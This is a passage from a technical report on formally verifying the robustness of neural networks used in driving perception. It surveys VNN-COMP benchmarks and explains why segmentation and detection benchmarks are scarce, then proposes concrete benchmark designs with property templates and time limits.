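The guarantee is weaker when the patch is on the pedestrian. If the patch covers the legs, removing everything below a horizontal line at the waist gives a copy that shows only the upper body. A detector may still recognise a person there, but its box will cover about half of the true one, so a property with an IoU threshold of 0.7 would fail. The defence can guarantee only that some box covers part of the pedestrian, which may well be enough for emergency braking.

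Blanked copies can also produce false detections, for instance when half a lamp post looks like a person. An attacker can still use a patch to make the detector report an object that isn't there, since the certificate covers only attacks that hide objects.

### Camera and laser scanner together

COMMIT, the framework by Huang and colleagues from the previous section, also relies on smoothing. When the vehicle ahead turns or moves away, both the camera image and the point cloud from the laser scanner (lidar) change. The method therefore adds random noise to both sensors and bounds the detector's smoothed output. Since pixel values and distances have different units, each sensor gets its own noise level. A change δ_c in the camera image and a change δ_l in the lidar points then count together as

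√(‖δ_c‖²/σ_c² + ‖δ_l‖²/σ_l²)

which replaces r/σ in the formulas above. Using one noise level for both would waste accuracy, because noise that barely affects an image could make the point cloud unusable.

A vehicle that turns by several degrees changes the data far more than a single smoothing certificate can cover. COMMIT therefore splits the range of angles or distances into small intervals and certifies each one separately. The whole range is certified only if every interval passes. Suppose that the camera term is at most 0.4 and the lidar term at most 0.3 between the middle of an interval and either end. The combined change is then at most √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is 0.69. If the detector reports the vehicle with enough confidence in at least 69% of the noisy copies at the middle, the median confidence stays above the threshold throughout the interval.

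Huang and colleagues tested several detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, because they needed images and lidar scans of the same vehicle at many exact angles and distances. They report that combining the sensors raised certified robustness by up to 48.39% over single-sensor detectors. Typical gains were smaller, but the result supports the idea that one sensor can compensate when the other becomes unreliable.

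The changes in these tests are much closer to real driving than noise of half a grey level, since vehicles turn and move away all the time. But the certificate depends on a limit on how much the data can change within each interval, which is hard to establish for a camera image because a pixel at the edge of the vehicle can jump from dark paint to bright sky. The certificate also covers only simulated images and scans, so applying it to a real car would require evidence that the simulator reproduces both sensors accurately.

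## Why driving perception has so few verification benchmarks

Only 111 of the 3,618 instances in VNN-COMP 2026 concern object detection, and none concern segmentation. The competition's results suggest that the number of outputs and the way people train the networks are obstacles. They are also evidence against network size and the competition's voting rules as explanations. The time needed to program support for new layers has become a weaker explanation since 2026. Low demand for proofs may also be a reason, but this is mostly conjecture.

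### Network size

Massena and colleagues attribute the shortage of benchmarks to the difficulty of verifying large networks. They write that the running time of formal methods usually grows quadratically with the number of units and layers, and that even the leading competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark in 2026, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. NNV and nnenum also entered but settled none of the properties.

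Some of these proofs are much more impressive than others, because the number of pixels that vary ranges from one to the whole image. The published description doesn't give the number for each instance, but most or all of the pixels probably vary in the three slowest instances. α,β-CROWN took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on those three, and between 9 and 26 seconds on the other 15. PyRAT and NeuralSAT failed only on the same three, and Vibecheck failed on two of them. The benchmark's six hours allow an average of 20 minutes per instance, so even the winner probably had only about two minutes to spare on each of the three.

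Each linear bound needs a coefficient for every input value that varies, so memory use grows with the number of varying values. Storing one bound for each of VGG-16's 13.6 million units takes 54 MB if one value varies and 8,200 GB if all 150,528 do. Skipping stable units and working in batches saves memory, but the running time then depends on how many units are unstable.

Other benchmarks from 2026 also show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty:

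| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| vggnet16_2022 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| tllverifybench_2023 | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cgan2026 | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| tinyimagenet_2024 | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| cifar100_2024 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| vit_2023 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

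This isn't a controlled comparison. The last three benchmarks exclude images whose robustness simple linear bounds could prove, and they allow only about 100 seconds per instance.

ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that makes existing benchmarks harder, comes closer to a controlled test. It makes stable units in an instance unstable without changing the function that the network computes. Whether the property holds therefore doesn't change, but proving it is harder, so Li and Nguyen allow verifiers three times as long for the rewritten instances.

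The number of unstable units is therefore a better explanation than the number of parameters. Noise on every pixel of a street photograph could make very many units unstable. A brightness change to the same photograph has only one varying input, so a verifier might handle it even on a large network. No documented benchmark in 2026 tests this on a full-size driving network.

### Outputs and properties

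Writing down the properties to verify is no longer a serious obstacle, even though a segmentation network makes hundreds of thousands of predictions and a detector's property may refer to thousands of candidate boxes. Carvana UNet counts the correct pixels inside the network, so its property file needs only one condition. Cersyve, a 2026 benchmark on safe controllers, combines the system's dynamics, the safety constraints and the controller in a single network, which leaves only two inequalities to check. VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express arithmetic that the first version could not.

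Even when the count is moved into the network, the verifier still has to bound it by working out which pixels can change, and a 1024 × 512 photograph has 360 times as many pixels as a Carvana image. The detection results are more encouraging, since verifiers proved most of the Yolo properties despite the 845 candidate boxes.

Some structures are so awkward that proposers change the network to avoid them:

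- A database index in the NN4Sys benchmark originally used several networks, with the first one choosing which network to run next. Tools did not support this choice well, so the proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job.
- The proposers of the transformer benchmark used fewer layers and attention heads than usual, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation.
- The Yolo benchmark shrinks the backbone and leaves out NMS.

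These changes make verification possible, but the proof applies to a modified network that nobody deploys. Agate, a verifier new in 2026, could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, such as NMS.

### Networks trained only for accuracy

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to label the training images correctly. Adversarial training adjusts them to label correctly the worst altered images that an attack can find. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set, often with interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to improve the guaranteed worst case.

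If training halves the weight in z₁ = 2x₁ in the small network from the first section, then a₁ is at most 1 and the interval bound on y rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so intervals alone prove the property. But the first hidden unit also responds only half as strongly to x₁, and a real network may need the stronger response to distinguish a pedestrian from a post.

The α,β-CROWN team ran into this trade-off when it built image classifiers for the 2022 competition. The team reported in the paper by Müller and colleagues that certified training alone led to low accuracy and adversarial training alone led to "unverifiable models", so it combined the two. One of the resulting networks labelled 55% of CIFAR-100 images correctly without an attack and 40% under attack. Simple linear bounds proved robustness for 29%.

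Accuracy falls further when training has to cover larger changes. Konstantin Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks drop from 84% accuracy when trained for ε = 2/255 to 57% for ε = 8/255. Proofs for certified networks can also take a long time. On his six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided after spending 1,000 seconds on each, a total of 35 days of computing on the undecided properties.

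None of the VNN-COMP detectors with a published description used certified training. The Yolo network was trained adversarially, which does not optimise a guaranteed bound. For segmentation, the closest equivalent to certified training is the Lipschitz network of Massena and colleagues. The restriction on its layers by itself lowered mean IoU by about 13 points.

The lack of robust training explains the scarcity of proofs better than the scarcity of benchmarks. The traffic-sign benchmark moved into the regular track in 2026 even though no verifier proved any of its 45 properties in 2023 or 2026. Verifiers can also prove properties of networks without robust training if those properties allow some errors. The description of Carvana UNet mentions no robust training, yet verifiers proved 39 of its 72 properties, probably because each property allows 142 wrong pixels.

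### Votes and time limits

The teams' vote and the six-hour limit could favour small networks that many tools can already load. The extended track is meant to prevent this by scoring benchmarks left out of the regular track.

However, the extended track attracts fewer tools. In 2026, only six of the 13 verifiers scored any points there. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NeuralSAT entered only the regular track in 2025, and it did so again in 2026. When the Yolo benchmark moved to the regular track, NeuralSAT attempted it and proved most of the instances. A benchmark in the extended track therefore counts towards a ranking, but its proposer may learn much less about how verifiers compare.

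The vote cannot explain why segmentation is absent, because the organisers have scored every benchmark proposed since 2024. The rules may have discouraged someone from proposing a segmentation benchmark, but there is no direct evidence for this.

The scoring rewards teams for taking on difficult benchmarks, because the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points however few instances it solves. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and earned 100 points, Vibecheck found 22 and earned 61, and PyRAT found one and earned 3. If only one tool supported a new segmentation network, its team could earn 100 points with a single proof.

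### Programming time

Daggitt (2026), who co-wrote VNN-LIB 2.0, says that PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, has more than 3,500 operator types. A verifier needs a sound way to bound each one that appears in a benchmark.

Verification tools take a lot of work to build and extend. Before nnenum could analyse VGG-16 in 2022, its author had to add code that converts max pooling into several ReLU layers. Bright, a newer tool from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. David Shriver entered an early version of Agate in the 2026 competition, and a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers counted 955 incorrect results, and Agate finished with zero points.

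Vibecheck is strong evidence that this obstacle is shrinking. Wehbe and Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. The tool combines bound propagation, star sets, integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. In the regular track it scored 2,278.6 points, close to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0 and far ahead of third-place PyRAT's 1,813.6.

Its results also suggest that it supports an unusually wide range of operators. It did well on all the detection benchmarks. On the new smart_turn_multimodal_2026 benchmark, only Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN settled any instances, and both settled all 50.

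A programming error in a verifier can produce a false proof, but the organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, compared with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. The benchmarks included SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks often miss. Vibecheck settled 53 of the 60 SoundnessBench instances. A clean record on known benchmarks is better evidence of correctness than exists for many hand-written tools, though it doesn't guarantee that every bounding rule is correct.

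A team that knows which bounding rules it needs can now implement them much faster, but Vibecheck doesn't show that expertise has become unnecessary. Bak had already written nnenum and proposed several benchmarks, and most of the methods in Vibecheck were well known. The tool also does worse on some of the hardest problems, such as VGG-16 and the traffic signs. Proposals for the 2026 competition closed before these results came out, so any effect on new benchmarks would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

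### Who asks for proofs

In other fields, proposers sometimes cite regulatory demands as a reason for their benchmarks. Collins Aerospace submitted networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. According to the benchmark's description in Müller and colleagues, safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance verification methods to win approval from certification authorities. In 2023 the company also published a report with EASA, the European aviation regulator, on using formal methods for machine learning. Another group, which proposed a benchmark on sentence classifiers, cites EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

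The descriptions of the driving benchmarks don't mention a regulator or a road-vehicle standard. Engineers at the carmaker Changan proposed Carvana UNet to encourage the development of tools for segmentation and detection. The description of the traffic-sign benchmark cites the danger of altered or partly hidden signs, and the description of the Yolo benchmark cites the importance of detection in safety-critical systems. SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, not a carmaker, paid the 2026 competition's computing costs.

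This is weak evidence that nobody demands formal proofs for cars, because benchmark proposers write short descriptions and most are academics with no vehicle to get approved. Whether anyone demands such proofs depends on what standards such as ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC 24029-2 require, and on what approval authorities accept as evidence. A standard could require evidence of robustness without requiring a formal proof.

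Carmakers can arguably do without robustness proofs. Passengers need the whole car to fail rarely on real roads, and a proof about faint noise on one photograph is very weak evidence of that. Test drives measure failures directly. A car can also compare several sensors, so it can still avoid a collision when it misses a pedestrian in the camera image.

Redundancy can greatly reduce failures if the sensors fail independently. Suppose the camera and the laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. Both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million cases. But if one in 100 camera misses has a cause that also blinds the scanner, such as thick fog, the combined rate is at least one in a million, which is 100 times higher.

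Testing also has a statistical limit. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one serious failure per 100 million kilometres, a carmaker needs about 300 million kilometres without a serious failure. A thousand cars averaging 50 km/h around the clock would take 250 days to drive that far. Strictly speaking, a new version of the network would require a new test, although simulation and earlier results can reduce the distance. Test drives also provide little evidence about attacks, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary driving doesn't produce.

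A robustness proof can rule out an attack within its perturbation set, but it cannot replace the 300 million kilometres of test driving, because it covers only the images it was run on. The case for proofs is therefore strongest where the perturbation set closely matches a known hazard. Most current benchmarks use faint pixel noise, and for that, carmakers may understandably prefer to spend their money on testing.

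### Why detection has benchmarks and segmentation does not

Most of these explanations apply to both segmentation and detection, so they can't explain why VNN-COMP has two or three detection benchmarks and no segmentation benchmark. Segmentation networks have more outputs, but in 2022 verifiers could already prove properties of a small one, Carvana UNet.

The Yolo and Carvana UNet benchmarks differ in who proposed them. The α,β-CROWN team created Yolo and enters the competition each year, so it can adapt its verifier and its benchmark to each other. The Changan engineers who proposed Carvana UNet had no verifier in the 2022 competition. After the organisers ran Carvana UNet unscored in 2023, no segmentation benchmark returned to the ballot.

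Two benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and CCTSDB may be a counterexample, since it has remained in the competition and may come from the same group at Changan. Still, the lack of a proposer explains the segmentation gap at least as well as any technical limit. Someone could test this by resubmitting Carvana UNet in 2027. Judging by the votes since 2024, the organisers would probably score it. The results would show whether current verifiers can settle the 33 open instances.

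## How to build a verification benchmark for driving perception

A benchmark needs photographs, networks, properties and time limits. Most of these choices have precedents in published benchmarks, but no published benchmark combines them for street scenes. The graded series of networks, the layers that encode the properties and the two complete designs below are proposals that nobody has yet built or run.

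### Which photographs to use

Four public datasets are the obvious candidates. The last column gives the height in pixels of a 1.7 m pedestrian 50 m away, which is the camera's focal length in pixels times 1.7/50.

| Dataset | Image size | Labels for every pixel | Boxes | Terms of use | Pedestrian at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 2048 × 1024 | 5,000 images, 19 classes in the standard evaluation | Can be derived from the outlines of single objects | Non-commercial, no passing on of images | 77 |
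| BDD100K | 1280 × 720 | 10,000 images, 19 classes | 100,000 images, 10 classes | Education, research and non-profit use, copying allowed | Varies, many cameras |
| nuScenes | 1600 × 900 | None for camera images | Three-dimensional, 40,000 moments from six cameras | Creative Commons, non-commercial, share-alike | 43 |
| KITTI | About 1242 × 375 | 200 training images | 7,481 training images | Creative Commons, non-commercial, share-alike | 25 |

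A dataset's terms of use matter more in a verification benchmark than in ordinary machine learning. A property file for pixel noise lists a lower and an upper bound for every pixel value, and the midpoint between them is the original value, so publishing the file also publishes the photograph. The Cityscapes terms allow people to share networks trained on the images, but not the images or modified versions of them. A proposer can therefore train on Cityscapes, but would need permission to put its photographs into a public instance.

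BDD100K is a reasonable choice for segmentation because it has many labelled images and researchers are allowed to redistribute them. For detection, KITTI's camera parameters are known, so a proposer can convert a pedestrian's height in pixels into a distance. Its labels also record whether something hides part of the pedestrian. The boxes in nuScenes are three-dimensional, and projecting them onto the image gives a looser outline than a box drawn by hand, so nuScenes is better suited to a benchmark that combines camera and laser scanner.

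### Shrinking and cropping

No current verifier could handle noise on every pixel of such large photographs, so the proposer has to reduce them. Shrinking a whole KITTI frame to 64 pixels wide reduces a pedestrian 25 m away from 49 pixels tall to between two and three, too few for a network to recognise a person. Cropping a 128 × 128 pixel window and halving its width and height also gives an image 64 pixels wide, but the pedestrian is still 24 pixels tall.

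Shrinking images moderately does little harm to the proof. If each new pixel is the average of a 2 × 2 block of old ones, changing every old value by at most ε changes every new value by at most ε. A proof for the small image at radius ε therefore covers the same noise on the full-size photograph, provided the car shrinks its photographs the same way. Counterexamples also carry over, unless they require a pixel in the full-size photograph to be darker than black or lighter than white.

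Cropping an image removes the surroundings, which can change the network's output. But in a purely convolutional network, each output depends only on a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. If that area lies inside the crop, and the crop lines up with the grid on which the network reduces the image, the output is the same as it would be on the full image. A proof about such an output covers noise on the full image, because the pixels outside the crop don't affect it.

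This argument fails for networks that average over the whole image or use attention, as many driving networks do. It also favours networks with small receptive fields, which are probably less accurate because they cannot use the wider scene.

### A ladder of networks

Two published benchmarks include networks that share one design but were trained in different ways, so that any difference in the results comes from the training. Müller and colleagues report that in 2022 the MN-BaB team from ETH Zurich submitted two image classifiers with the same design, one trained against a weaker attack and the other against a stronger one. The CORA benchmark contains nine networks with the same design, one for each combination of three datasets and three training methods.

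A driving benchmark could include networks of several sizes, with one segmentation network and one detector at each size. Each network would come in three versions, one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained to make its robustness easier to prove.

| Rung | Input | Segmentation | Detection | Likely results today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 × 64 window | Small U-Net, 131,072 ReLUs | One-stage detector, 40,960 ReLUs | Proofs for noise on every pixel |
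| 2 | 128 × 128 window | Same design, four times the channels, 2.1 million ReLUs | Same design, four times the channels, 655,360 ReLUs | Proofs for blur, few for noise |
| 3 | Whole frame, about 640 pixels wide | Compact real-time network | YOLOv5n or similar | Counterexamples, perhaps proofs for blur |
| 4 | Full camera image | Network fit for use in a car | Network fit for use in a car | Counterexamples and statistical certificates |

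The step between the first two rungs is large because of memory. Storing one linear bound per ReLU takes 6.4 GB for the small U-Net if every colour value varies. On the second rung it takes 412 GB, so a verifier has to work in many batches. If only the strength of a blur varies, the same bounds take 8 MB. Properties with a single varying number offer the best chance of a proof on a large network, so every rung should include some.

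The α,β-CROWN team's classifiers from 2022 are a starting point for the provable version. The team gave the certified part of the training objective a weight of 95% or 99% and the adversarial part the rest, because interval arithmetic could easily verify networks trained with the certified part alone, which would have made them useless for comparing verifiers. On the third rung, the Lipschitz network of Massena and colleagues could serve as the provable version.

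The proposer should publish both pixel accuracy and IoU for each network, because pixel accuracy is a poor measure of how well a network segments objects when background fills most of an image. Pal and colleagues offer five networks for images with several digits, with mean IoUs between 0.62 and 0.83. The network with the highest IoU labels 97.1% of the pixels correctly, a lower percentage than three of the others.

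### Property templates

Four templates cover the most important failures. Each names a pedestrian, but the proposer could substitute any other safety-critical class.

| Template | What must hold for every allowed change | Where to encode it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian kept (segmentation) | At most k of the pedestrian's pixels lose their label | Extra layers and one condition |
| Area clear (segmentation) | At most k pixels of an empty area become "pedestrian" | Extra layers and one condition |
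| Pedestrian found (detection) | Some candidate box is confident, has the right class and fits the pedestrian | Extra layers and one condition |
| No false pedestrian (detection) | No candidate in an empty area passes the threshold as a pedestrian | Property file alone |

The property file has to refer to something that the network computes for one image. In their example, Pal and colleagues instead write limits on the robustness value directly into the file. That value describes the whole perturbation set, so no single run of the network can output it.

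For segmentation, that can be a count of correct pixels. Let m be the pedestrian score of a pixel minus its best rival score, so that the network labels the pixel "pedestrian" when m is positive. An exact count needs a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at m = 0. Many verifiers don't support such a jump, and it gives a gradient attack no slope to follow. Two ReLUs can replace it with a ramp:

g(m) = max(0, m/γ) − max(0, m/γ − 1)

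The ramp is 0 up to m = 0, rises to 1 at m = γ and stays there. It never exceeds the true count for the pixel, so the sum of g over the pedestrian's pixels is at most the number of correct ones. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and may lose 20 of them. The number of correct pixels is a whole number, so a sum above 79 guarantees at least 80. The output part of the file, which describes a counterexample, is then a single line:

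```
(assert (<= Y_0 79.0))
```

A proof for the ramp also holds for the exact count, but a counterexample may not, because the ramp only partly counts pixels with margins between 0 and γ. A smaller γ reduces this problem but steepens the ramp, which usually loosens the bounds. To limit false pedestrian pixels, the proposer can instead use g(m + γ), which is never below the true count.

For detection, the raw outputs of a YOLO-style network are easier to bound than the finished boxes. The network turns a raw value c into a confidence with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ), which always increases with c, so a confidence above 0.25 is equivalent to a raw value above −1.0986. A box's centre comes from a sigmoid, and its width and height come from an exponential, which also always increases. A tolerance for any of these is therefore a range for one raw output, and the verifier never has to bound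 the sigmoid or the exponential.

With three classes, a candidate counts as detecting the pedestrian if it meets eleven conditions: one for confidence, one for each of the two rival classes, and two each for the horizontal centre, vertical centre, width and height. An extra layer can compute the smallest of the eleven margins for each candidate, then the largest result across all nearby candidates. Since min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b), each comparison takes one ReLU, and 18 candidates need 197 ReLUs.

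The false-pedestrian template needs no extra layers. If each candidate has eight outputs, starting with its confidence and its scores for pedestrian, cyclist and car, the file lists one alternative per candidate. For two candidates it looks like this:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_0 -1.0987) (>= Y_1 Y_2) (>= Y_1 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_8 -1.0987) (>= Y_9 Y_10) (>= Y_9 Y_11))
))
```

Rounding the threshold down makes the file cover slightly more than it has to, so a proof remains valid.

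### Setting the difficulty

Many benchmarks no longer distinguish good verifiers from basic ones. Ladner and colleagues report that seven verifiers settled all 62 instances of the benchmark on wear in aircraft parts. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 152 of 180 instances, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, settled 147, 126 of them by finding counterexamples. A driving benchmark with networks trained in three ways could easily have the same problem, because any attack can break the ordinarily trained ones.

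Proposers have published several recipes for avoiding this. Each fills the six-hour cap or comes close to it:

| Benchmark | How the proposers choose instances | Instances and limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL21 | A separate ε for each image, between two search results | 30 × 720 s | 21,600 s |
| SRI ResNet | 0.7 times the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds | 72 × 300 s | 21,600 s |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | Fixed ε, without instances that linear bounds prove | 200 × 100 s | 20,000 s |
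| Challenging Certified Training | Fixed ε per network, sampled by run time | 60 × 360 s on average | 21,600 s |

**OVAL21** adjusts ε. For each image, one binary search finds the largest ε at which an attack still fails, and a second finds the smallest ε at which simple bounds no longer prove the property. Below the lower of these two values the instance is too easy to prove, and above the higher one it is too easy to refute. The proposers choose a point two thirds of the way up:

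ε = ⅓ · (lower value) + ⅔ · (higher value)

If simple bounds fail at 2/255 and above and the attack succeeds at 8/255 and above, ε is 6/255. This method of choosing ε works for networks that differ widely in robustness. But ε then depends on the tools available in 2021, not on any hazard on the road. It also differs from image to image, so the results don't show what share of images is robust at any one ε.

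The SRI ResNet recipe needs only the attack. It searches only up to 0.005, so no instance allows a change of more than 0.0035, or about 0.9 of a grey level.

**Filtering** keeps ε fixed and removes instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out every image whose robustness plain linear bounds can prove, but keeps some with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the total. The filter worked. In 2026, SuperSimple proved none of the 200 remaining properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127, although SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and may also have run out of time. The vision transformer benchmark removes both images that are too easy to prove and images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeds.

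Filtering removes many images. On one of the CIFAR-100 networks from 2022, only 11.3% of the test images would pass a filter that removes the easy cases, which are the images an attack breaks and those that linear bounds verify. At that rate, the 500 validation photographs of Cityscapes would yield about 57 instances with one window per photograph. The proposer may therefore need several windows per photograph or a larger dataset.

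**Challenging Certified Training**, Konstantin Kaulen's 2026 benchmark, sorts instances by the time a strong verifier needs. Kaulen started from the 60,000 α,β-CROWN runs described in the previous section, each limited to 1,000 seconds. For each of the six networks, he drew two properties that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000 and three that timed out.

The resulting 60 instances separate the tools well. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Only 24 came from the two faster groups, so α,β-CROWN must have settled at least 14 of the harder instances.

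Timeouts account for 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original runs, so the sample is far from typical. This is harmless as long as the proposer publishes the size of each group, because readers can then weight the results. A bigger concern is that difficulty was measured with only one verifier, α,β-CROWN. An instance on which it times out may be easy for a tool that works differently. Sorting the instances with two unrelated verifiers would reduce this bias but double the computing time.

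**ReluSplitter** creates difficulty instead of searching for it. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), the paper by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that introduced the program, argues that many existing benchmarks have become trivial, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. One identity that lets the program add unstable ReLUs without changing the network's output is

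z = τ + max(0, z − τ) − max(0, τ − z)

It holds for every z. If τ lies inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable.

The two-pixel edge detector from the section on input changes illustrates the effect. Its output is y = p₁ − p₂ − 0.1, with p₁ = 0.6 + b, p₂ = 0.4 + b and b between −0.2 and 0.2, and linear bounds prove y > 0 at once. Rewriting p₁ with τ = 0.6 gives

y = 0.1 + max(0, b) − max(0, −b) − b

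This is still 0.1 for every b. But the verifier now has to approximate two ReLUs, and the best lower bound it can get this way is 0, so the proof fails. Splitting the range at b = 0 makes both ReLUs stable again and restores the bound of 0.1.

The 2026 benchmark applies ReluSplitter to instances from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and OVAL21, and has 120 instances. If someone has already solved the original instance, the answer to the harder version is also known. However, the extra ReLUs serve no purpose in the network, and a verifier that recognises the split pairs could merge them. For driving, ReluSplitter is a sensible way to keep an old benchmark useful, but it doesn't make a small network more like a large one.

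Filtering at a fixed ε suits a driving benchmark best, because the perturbation bound is then the same for every image. The limit on lost pixels should also stay fixed, because raising it to make an instance provable would soon allow whole pedestrians to disappear from the network's output.

### Two worked designs

Both designs belong at the benchmark's first level. They use the same windows for all three versions of a network and combine noise on every pixel with a three-pixel diagonal blur whose strength ranges from zero to full.

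| | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | BDD100K | KITTI |
| Input | 128 × 128 window, halved to 64 × 64 | The same |
| Numbers that vary | 12,288 for noise, 1 for blur | The same |
| Parameters | 22,505 | 70,800 |
| ReLUs | 131,072 | 40,960 |
| Windows | 6 with a pedestrian, 2 without | 15 with a pedestrian, 5 without |
| Noise | ε = 1/255 and 2/255 | ε = 1/255 and 2/255 |
| Thresholds | At most 20 pixels lost or wrongly added | Confidence 0.25, centre within 2 pixels, width and height within 4 |
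| Noise instances | 48 × 420 s = 20,160 s | 120 × 165 s = 19,800 s |
| Blur instances | 24 × 60 s = 1,440 s | 60 × 30 s = 1,800 s |
| Total | 72 instances, 21,600 s | 180 instances, 21,600 s |

The segmentation network is a U-Net that separates pedestrians from everything else, so it needs only one score per pixel. It has convolutions with 8, 16 and 32 channels at full, half and quarter resolution, then a second 32-channel convolution. Two upsampling steps, with a 16-channel convolution between them, return to full resolution. No label depends on a pixel more than 13 pixels away, so the labels in the middle 38 × 38 pixels are the same as they would be on the whole photograph. A pedestrian 24 pixels tall fits into that area.

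The windows should show pedestrians of at least 80 pixels, so that losing 20 leaves most of the person visible. Each version of the network should miss at most five of the pedestrian's pixels on the unaltered window. Otherwise a counterexample might only show that the network was already inaccurate.

It makes sense to spend most of the six hours on noise, rather than divide them equally into 300 seconds for each of the 72 instances, because a verifier can quickly split a single blur parameter into small intervals. The U-Net has 131,072 ReLUs, which is within the range of the 2022 CIFAR-100 classifiers (55,000 to 287,000). This suggests that current verifiers can prove some of the properties, though the U-Net has four times as many inputs as those classifiers.

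The proposer could test 100 candidate windows before choosing the eight. With nine instances per window and the time limits above, one verifier would need at most 75 hours, or about $225 at three dollars an hour. The proposer would discard every window on which a basic tool settles all nine instances, then draw eight of the others at random. Filtering whole windows preserves the comparison between the three kinds of training but leaves in some easy instances. Eight windows are enough to compare verifiers but far too few to show which training method is best.

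The detector has five convolutional layers with 16, 32, 32, 64 and 64 channels. Three of the layers halve the resolution, leaving an 8 × 8 grid of cells with two candidate boxes each. Each candidate depends on an area of 39 × 39 pixels. For the nine middle cells, this area lies entirely inside the window, and the property refers to their 18 candidates. Any of these that finds the pedestrian in the window would also find the pedestrian when the detector runs on the whole frame at half size.

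A pedestrian 24 pixels tall in the window is about 26 m from the KITTI camera. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 21 m to stop, so a missed detection at this distance could matter. If the pedestrian's box is 12 pixels wide, the tolerances guarantee an IoU of at least 0.56. In the worst case, the predicted box is four pixels too narrow and four too short, which gives an IoU of (8 × 20)/(12 × 24).

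The property does not include NMS, so the proposer should select pedestrians with nobody close by. Otherwise, NMS could replace the correct box with a neighbour's.

This design has more instances and shorter time limits than the segmentation design. On the existing Yolo benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved most properties within seconds and left the others unresolved after about five minutes. If the new detector behaves similarly, longer limits would resolve few additional properties, and more windows would cover a wider range of scenes.

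Such small networks may not recognise pedestrians reliably. If the version with ordinary training misses many clearly visible ones, the proposer should add channels before collecting any instances, even if that means fewer proofs.

### Does a small network represent the one in the car?

Existing detection benchmarks have taken opposite approaches to this problem. The α,β-CROWN team shrank its Yolo network, and verifiers proved most of the properties, but nobody would put that network in a vehicle. *Object Detection for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) instead proposes a YOLO network with millions of parameters and defines its properties in the regions around the objects to be detected. That description would fit the undocumented Collins Aerospace benchmark, which may therefore use a realistic network, but verifiers found only counterexamples for it.

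The objection to small networks is serious because a deployed network has a wider view of the scene, often uses attention, and usually has not been trained for robustness. A proof about a U-Net with 22,505 parameters is therefore no evidence that a deployed network is robust.

Small benchmarks can help researchers compare and improve verifiers that may later handle larger networks, but progress carries over only if the larger problem is difficult for the same reasons. Although verification time on ACAS Xu fell from days to minutes, ACAS Xu has only five inputs. A method that splits inputs into small ranges can do very well on it and still fail on images.

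Comparing how verifiers rank on the first two rungs of the ladder would show whether the small networks are a useful guide to the larger ones. If the order changes, they are not, and proposers should concentrate on the higher rungs.

Another reply to the objection is to put the small network in the car. It could run beside the main network as an independent check that looks only for pedestrians directly ahead and can request braking. A proof would then apply to a network that the car uses. The small network must find enough pedestrians to be useful, and it must not request braking for shadows. This is probably the best reply, but nobody has yet demonstrated that accuracy for networks of this size.

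## How to judge a benchmark and the verifiers run on it

A verifier's score depends partly on the benchmark. A good benchmark separates strong tools from weak ones, contains both true and false properties, exposes wrong answers, and tests for a failure that matters on the road. Someone proposing a benchmark can check each of these, mostly with results that the VNN-COMP organisers already publish.

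### Separating the tools

Running a basic verifier on a benchmark shows how much of it is easy. Ladner and colleagues say this is one reason Konstantin Kaulen entered one, SuperSimple. In 2026, it settled 149 of the 150 instances in the malware benchmark (malbeware) but only 8 of the 72 in the detection benchmark yolo_2023. The best tool settled all 150 malware instances and 66 of the detection instances.

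A low score for SuperSimple doesn't show that a benchmark can separate the leading tools. On the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, SuperSimple settled 15 of 60 instances, but nine other tools settled all 60. Those results distinguish a basic tool from a good one, but they don't show which good tool is better. Anyone proposing a benchmark should therefore also count the instances on which the leading tools differ.

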